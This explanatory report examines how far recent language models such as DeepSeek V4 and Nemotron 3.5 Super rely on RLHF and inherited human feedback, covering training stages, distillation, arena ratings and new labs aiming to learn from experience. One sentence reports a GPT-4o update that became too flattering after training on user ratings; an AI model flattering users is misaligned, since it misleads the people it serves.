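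The human annotations that remain may matter despite being few, as the human-matched grading examples did in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. DeepSeek expects its model's reasoning to make the scores more robust, but a model that judges its own answers may still miss its own mistakes.

DeepSeek used these rewards to train more than ten specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and programming. It then trained the finished model to match all of these specialists, rather than training it directly on the rewards. DeepSeek's model card describes the same two stages, which followed pretraining on more than 32 trillion tokens.

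### Nemotron 3.5 Super, stage by stage

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), an October report from the chipmaker Nvidia, gives one of the most detailed recent training recipes. Super has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. Its post-training began with imitating examples, much of that material written by other models. Kimi K3 solved the mathematics and science problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote proofs, and GLM-5.2 wrote programs for coding competition problems. For ordinary conversation, Nvidia used replies from recent Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models.

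Nvidia then trained the model with 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The model wrote 8,192 answers in each step, nearly a million in total. Nvidia sent each answer to a checker or a reward model, depending on the task. One set of 2,847 problems from programming olympiads came with tests, and a program earned a reward only if it got full marks.

Nvidia then trained copies of this model as specialists. It trained the reasoning copy mainly on science questions. Nvidia used a DeepSeek model to check whether this copy's answers to the science and mathematics questions matched the reference answers, so even rewards based on an answer key involved an AI judge.

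Human comparisons mattered most for the specialist in conversation, which Nvidia calls the alignment teacher. Nvidia trained it mainly with RLHF and included newly collected preference data. A reward model compared each of the specialist's answers with a fixed answer from Gemma 4 and averaged scores on several criteria. Nvidia also trained the specialist to decline questions it can't answer.

To combine the specialists, Nvidia had the original model, now called the student, write new answers. For each token, the specialist in that subject calculated how probable it would have made the same token. Training then used:

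advantage = log(specialist's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the specialist gives it 60%, the advantage is +1.10 and training makes the token more probable. If the specialist gives it only 5%, the advantage is −1.39 and training makes the token less probable. The specialists provide feedback on every token, whereas a checker usually gives one reward for a whole answer.

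In a second round, Nvidia replaced the specialist's probability with a weighted average of the specialist's probability (20%) and the student's (80%). The advantages in the example shrink to +0.34 and −0.16, and no token's advantage can fall below −0.22. This stopped a few tokens to which a specialist assigned very low probability from dominating the training.

The alignment teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second, or about 15,400 of 56,300 prompts (27%) given Nvidia's batch sizes. No person judged the answers to those prompts. People's preferences reached the student through a reward model and then through the alignment teacher.

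### The same human comparisons in several models

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which covers an earlier Nvidia model, describes a reward model trained on human comparisons from HelpSteer3, Nvidia's own collection, and from part of a public set of 140,000 votes between chatbots. Nvidia used reinforcement learning to train the reward model to reason about two answers, then predict which one people had preferred and how helpful they had found each. These predictions were scored against the human labels.

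*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same data with a reward model built from Qwen3. It also gave a bonus to good, concise answers, because RLHF otherwise tended to make answers longer. A later model can therefore depend heavily on human comparisons even if its developers collect no new ones.

Nvidia has also changed when it uses RLHF in training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trained the model first with checkers, then on long software tasks, and then with RLHF, which was meant to improve instruction-following, robustness and "overall interaction quality". The 3.5 version used both checkers and preference rewards from the start of reinforcement learning, before training moved to the specialists.

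### What people thought of the results

Nvidia's report compares Super with its larger predecessor, Nemotron 3 Ultra, in two ways. On Nvidia's own chat test, a Gemini model compared each answer with one from an earlier contest between chatbots. Super won 53% of the time and Ultra 34%. But on Text Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, Super's preliminary rating was 1413 and Ultra's was 1445. The rating formula gives Super about a 45% chance of beating Ultra:

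chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

The gap nearly disappears when the site adjusts for style, and an adjustment for factual accuracy puts Super ahead. The two tests also used different prompts and opponents. Even so, a developer who had relied on the Gemini judge alone would have expected Super to win easily.

The Text Arena ratings also allow a rough comparison with DeepSeek's approach. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the smaller model in the V4 series, had a style-adjusted rating of 1436 against Super's 1420, which would give it about a 52% chance of beating Super. DeepSeek used few human annotations, yet evidently produced a model that people liked about as much. However, V4 Flash has more than twice as many parameters as Super, so this doesn't show that the two training methods work equally well.

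The models differ much more in how often they guess. On the public questions from AA-Omniscience, a later version of V4 Flash answered 45% correctly and Super answered 26%. But when V4 Flash couldn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 96% of the time, compared with 30% for Super. Under the test's usual scoring, Super would get about +4 and V4 Flash about −8. Nvidia's training in declining questions probably helped Super, but it ran alongside RLHF, so the result doesn't show what human comparisons contributed.

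### Experts who build tasks

Some companies now pay people to write problems and graders instead of comparing answers. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) tested five sets of tasks from Surge AI, a company that sells human-made training data. The tasks covered software engineering, instructions with many constraints, long sequences of tool use, charts and business documents. The researchers trained a separate small set of added parameters on each set of tasks, with no example answers and no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

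The software tasks raised Super's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a test of programming agents, from 86.9% to 92.1%, cutting its failures by about 40%. The experts used their judgement to choose realistic problems and decide what would count as solving them. They didn't need to judge the model's answers one by one, because the tasks came with tests or scoring lists.

### What closed laboratories disclose

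The leading closed laboratories publish much less about their recipes. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and training in selected character traits, but doesn't give the amount of each. OpenAI confirmed that users' ratings had contributed to the reward for a GPT-4o update, but only because the update had made the model too flattering.

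These disclosures show that the companies had not abandoned human feedback by 2025, but do not reveal how much worse the models would have been without it.

### Inherited human feedback

A model can learn from RLHF done on somebody else's model. If labellers preferred one chatbot's polite refusals or numbered lists, a new model trained to imitate that chatbot will learn the same habits, although no labeller saw the new model's answers. It may also copy confident mistakes that the labellers failed to catch.

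Nemotron 3.5 Super could have inherited human preferences in this way from every model whose answers it imitated. For example, if later Kimi models kept K2's method, some of the preferences that trained K2's judge would have reached Nemotron through Kimi K3. Olmo 3 Think has a similar link to human preferences through Qwen3, whose developers trained a reward model on human preference data.

A model can inherit human judgement from existing AI assistants even before post-training. For Super's continued pretraining, Nvidia used an instruction-tuned Gemma model to translate English documents into Indian languages, grade the translations and rewrite the poor ones. About a tenth of the 65 billion tokens in a later stage, still before post-training, were records of AI agents at work.

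Ordinary web text now contains chatbot answers too, and DeepSeek acknowledged that this was true of the text used to train R1-Zero's base model. Even a tiny share could matter. If one in 10,000 of that model's 14.8 trillion training tokens came from chatbot answers, and each answer was 500 tokens long, the model would have been trained on about three million of them. For comparison, OpenAI's contractors wrote answers to only about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT.

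Training on an answer once during pretraining probably has less effect than a dedicated stage of imitation. But it could still teach a base model the style of an assistant's replies, and reinforcement learning could then make that style more common. This may be one reason it takes so little to get recent base models to reason step by step or answer a question directly.

A company can save money by using preferences inherited from earlier models instead of hiring labellers. But a researcher who wants to know whether capable assistants could exist if nobody had ever used RLHF has to account for the human feedback behind those preferences.

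### Looking for a clean test

Computer vision has a similar problem with the word "unsupervised". *Position: Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning* (Lao, 2026) argues that people supervise a model whenever they choose its data, even if they label nothing. A photographer who centres a tiger in the picture has already separated the object from the background. Image searches for cups mostly return cups with the handle on the right. A model trained on such pictures may seem to discover objects by itself, even though it has learned partly from how people take photographs.

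Lao examined 287 papers with "unsupervised" in their titles from a leading vision conference. Between 2020 and 2025, a growing share relied on models that someone else had pretrained, and much of that reliance was on a few model families. If many methods start from the same few models, they may all succeed for reasons that have little to do with the methods.

Language models depend on human choices in much the same way. OpenAI filtered GPT-3's web text partly by its resemblance to pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, so a form of human approval shaped a base model that had never been through RLHF. But if every human choice counts as human feedback, the claim that language models need it becomes trivial. Lao more usefully proposes that researchers state which parts of their method depend on which human choices. Lao also accepts that some useful structure, such as the geometry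 of a scene, doesn't come from human preferences.

A clean test of RLHF would need a base model trained on text from before chatbots became common. Its post-training could use checkers, but not a chat model as a teacher or judge. Researchers could also train two base models on the same recent text, removing chatbot answers from one model's copy, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. The difference between the two models would show how much the chatbot answers contribute, though finding and removing them all would be difficult.

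Neither R1-Zero nor Olmo 3 RL-Zero meets these conditions, because both base models learned from recent text. The Claude 4 Sonnet-based assistant trained on labels from a base model has the same problem. LIMA comes closer, since its base model learned mainly from web pages collected by 2020. Although LIMA avoided RLHF, it still relied on people's judgements of which answers were better, because some of its 1,000 examples were answers from question-and-answer websites, chosen because users had voted for them.

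LIMA is also weak by current standards, so it can't show that a model could reach today's abilities without RLHF.

### Attempts to start without human data

Two new companies want to avoid the problem by having their systems learn from experience. David Silver, who led the research behind AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind and became a director of Ineffable Intelligence in January 2026. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the London company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round ever. The company says it aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning.

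In June, Ineffable Intelligence chose Google Cloud to supply its computing. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes the company as "anti-LLM" and its planned systems as "superlearners". Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, notes that the company had no product. In September, the company confirmed that it had hired six people it calls cofounders, but declined to comment further.

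The main evidence for the plan is therefore Silver's earlier work. AlphaZero mastered board games from their rules, but a general system would need some equivalent of the rules for medicine, business or conversation. Three of the new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, because it would hardly ever have found a sensible strategy by playing at random.

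Richard Sutton, who wrote the essay on experience with Silver, founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with a former student, Khurram Javed. The company is named after OaK, short for "options and knowledge", Sutton's proposed design for an agent that keeps learning for as long as it runs. The agent would receive only observations and rewards, and would set itself smaller problems. If it detected a feature of its surroundings, such as an open door, it would learn a skill for producing that feature. It could then plan using these skills instead of individual movements.

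Sutton argues that developers shouldn't build what people have already discovered into their systems. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the founders call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations. They aim to build a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

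Oak Lab has a research programme but no working alternative to language models. According to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (Hu, 2026), Richard Sutton told a conference in Shanghai that nobody can build OaK yet, and that general AI may take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

Even if both companies succeed, people will still have to choose the reward. A system that learned entirely from experience also would not automatically know what a user means by "a nice weekend away". It could learn that by talking to people, but it would then be learning from human data and quite possibly from human approval.

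### Which models count as "without RLHF"?

The table sorts these cases by the two milder meanings of the phrase. It covers only each model's own post-training, not anything the model may have inherited.

| Model | Did without human comparisons? | Did without any human labels? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Yes | No: answer keys and tests |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes, for helpfulness | No: edited examples, answer keys and tests |
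| Olmo 3 Think and RL-Zero | Yes | No: answer keys and tests |
| Kimi K2 | Probably not: preference data trained its judge | No |
| DeepSeek V4 | Unclear: a small set of human annotations | No |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | No | No |
| LIMA | Yes, apart from website votes | No: example answers |
| Claude 4 Sonnet-based assistant | Yes | Yes, in training, though a production reward model scored it |

None of these models meets the stricter meanings, because people defined success for all of them and they all learned from human text. Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab want to build systems that don't start from human data. Cowsik and colleagues' self-play pretraining started without human data, but it produced a model that predicts bytes, not an assistant.

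### If nobody had developed RLHF

Whether developers still need RLHF is a separate question from how AI would have progressed without it. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 research at OpenAI and DeepMind that trained simulated robots from human comparisons, addressed the historical question in a January 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Some people worried about AI risk had accused the 2017 work of speeding up dangerous progress by making language models more profitable. Christiano replied that its effect on the pace of AI had probably been small.

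Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because imitation worked nearly as well and simple measures could fix the most obvious problems. It would become more important as models improved, but by then others would have had good reason to develop it. Holding it back might also have led people to underestimate language models for longer, followed by a more sudden rush once they noticed their mistake.

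Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. ChatGPT, released two months earlier, had drawn enormous attention and investment to AI, and Habryka thought RLHF had helped solve one of the main problems that kept customers from using language models. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded more because it was a free, easy-to-use conversational product, and that a version trained only on good example dialogues would have had a similar effect.

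In OpenAI's own tests, labellers clearly preferred InstructGPT to the imitation-only model, but they also ranked that model above plain GPT-3. Nobody released the imitation-only model as a free chatbot to millions of people, so there is no direct evidence of how users would have reacted to it.

Christiano's claim that others would have developed the method is easier to defend. Researchers had trained robots and game-playing programs from human preferences before 2017, and language models gave companies an obvious reason to try it. The timing is harder to judge, and even a delay of a year or two could have changed which company released the first popular chatbot and how much its rivals spent to catch up.
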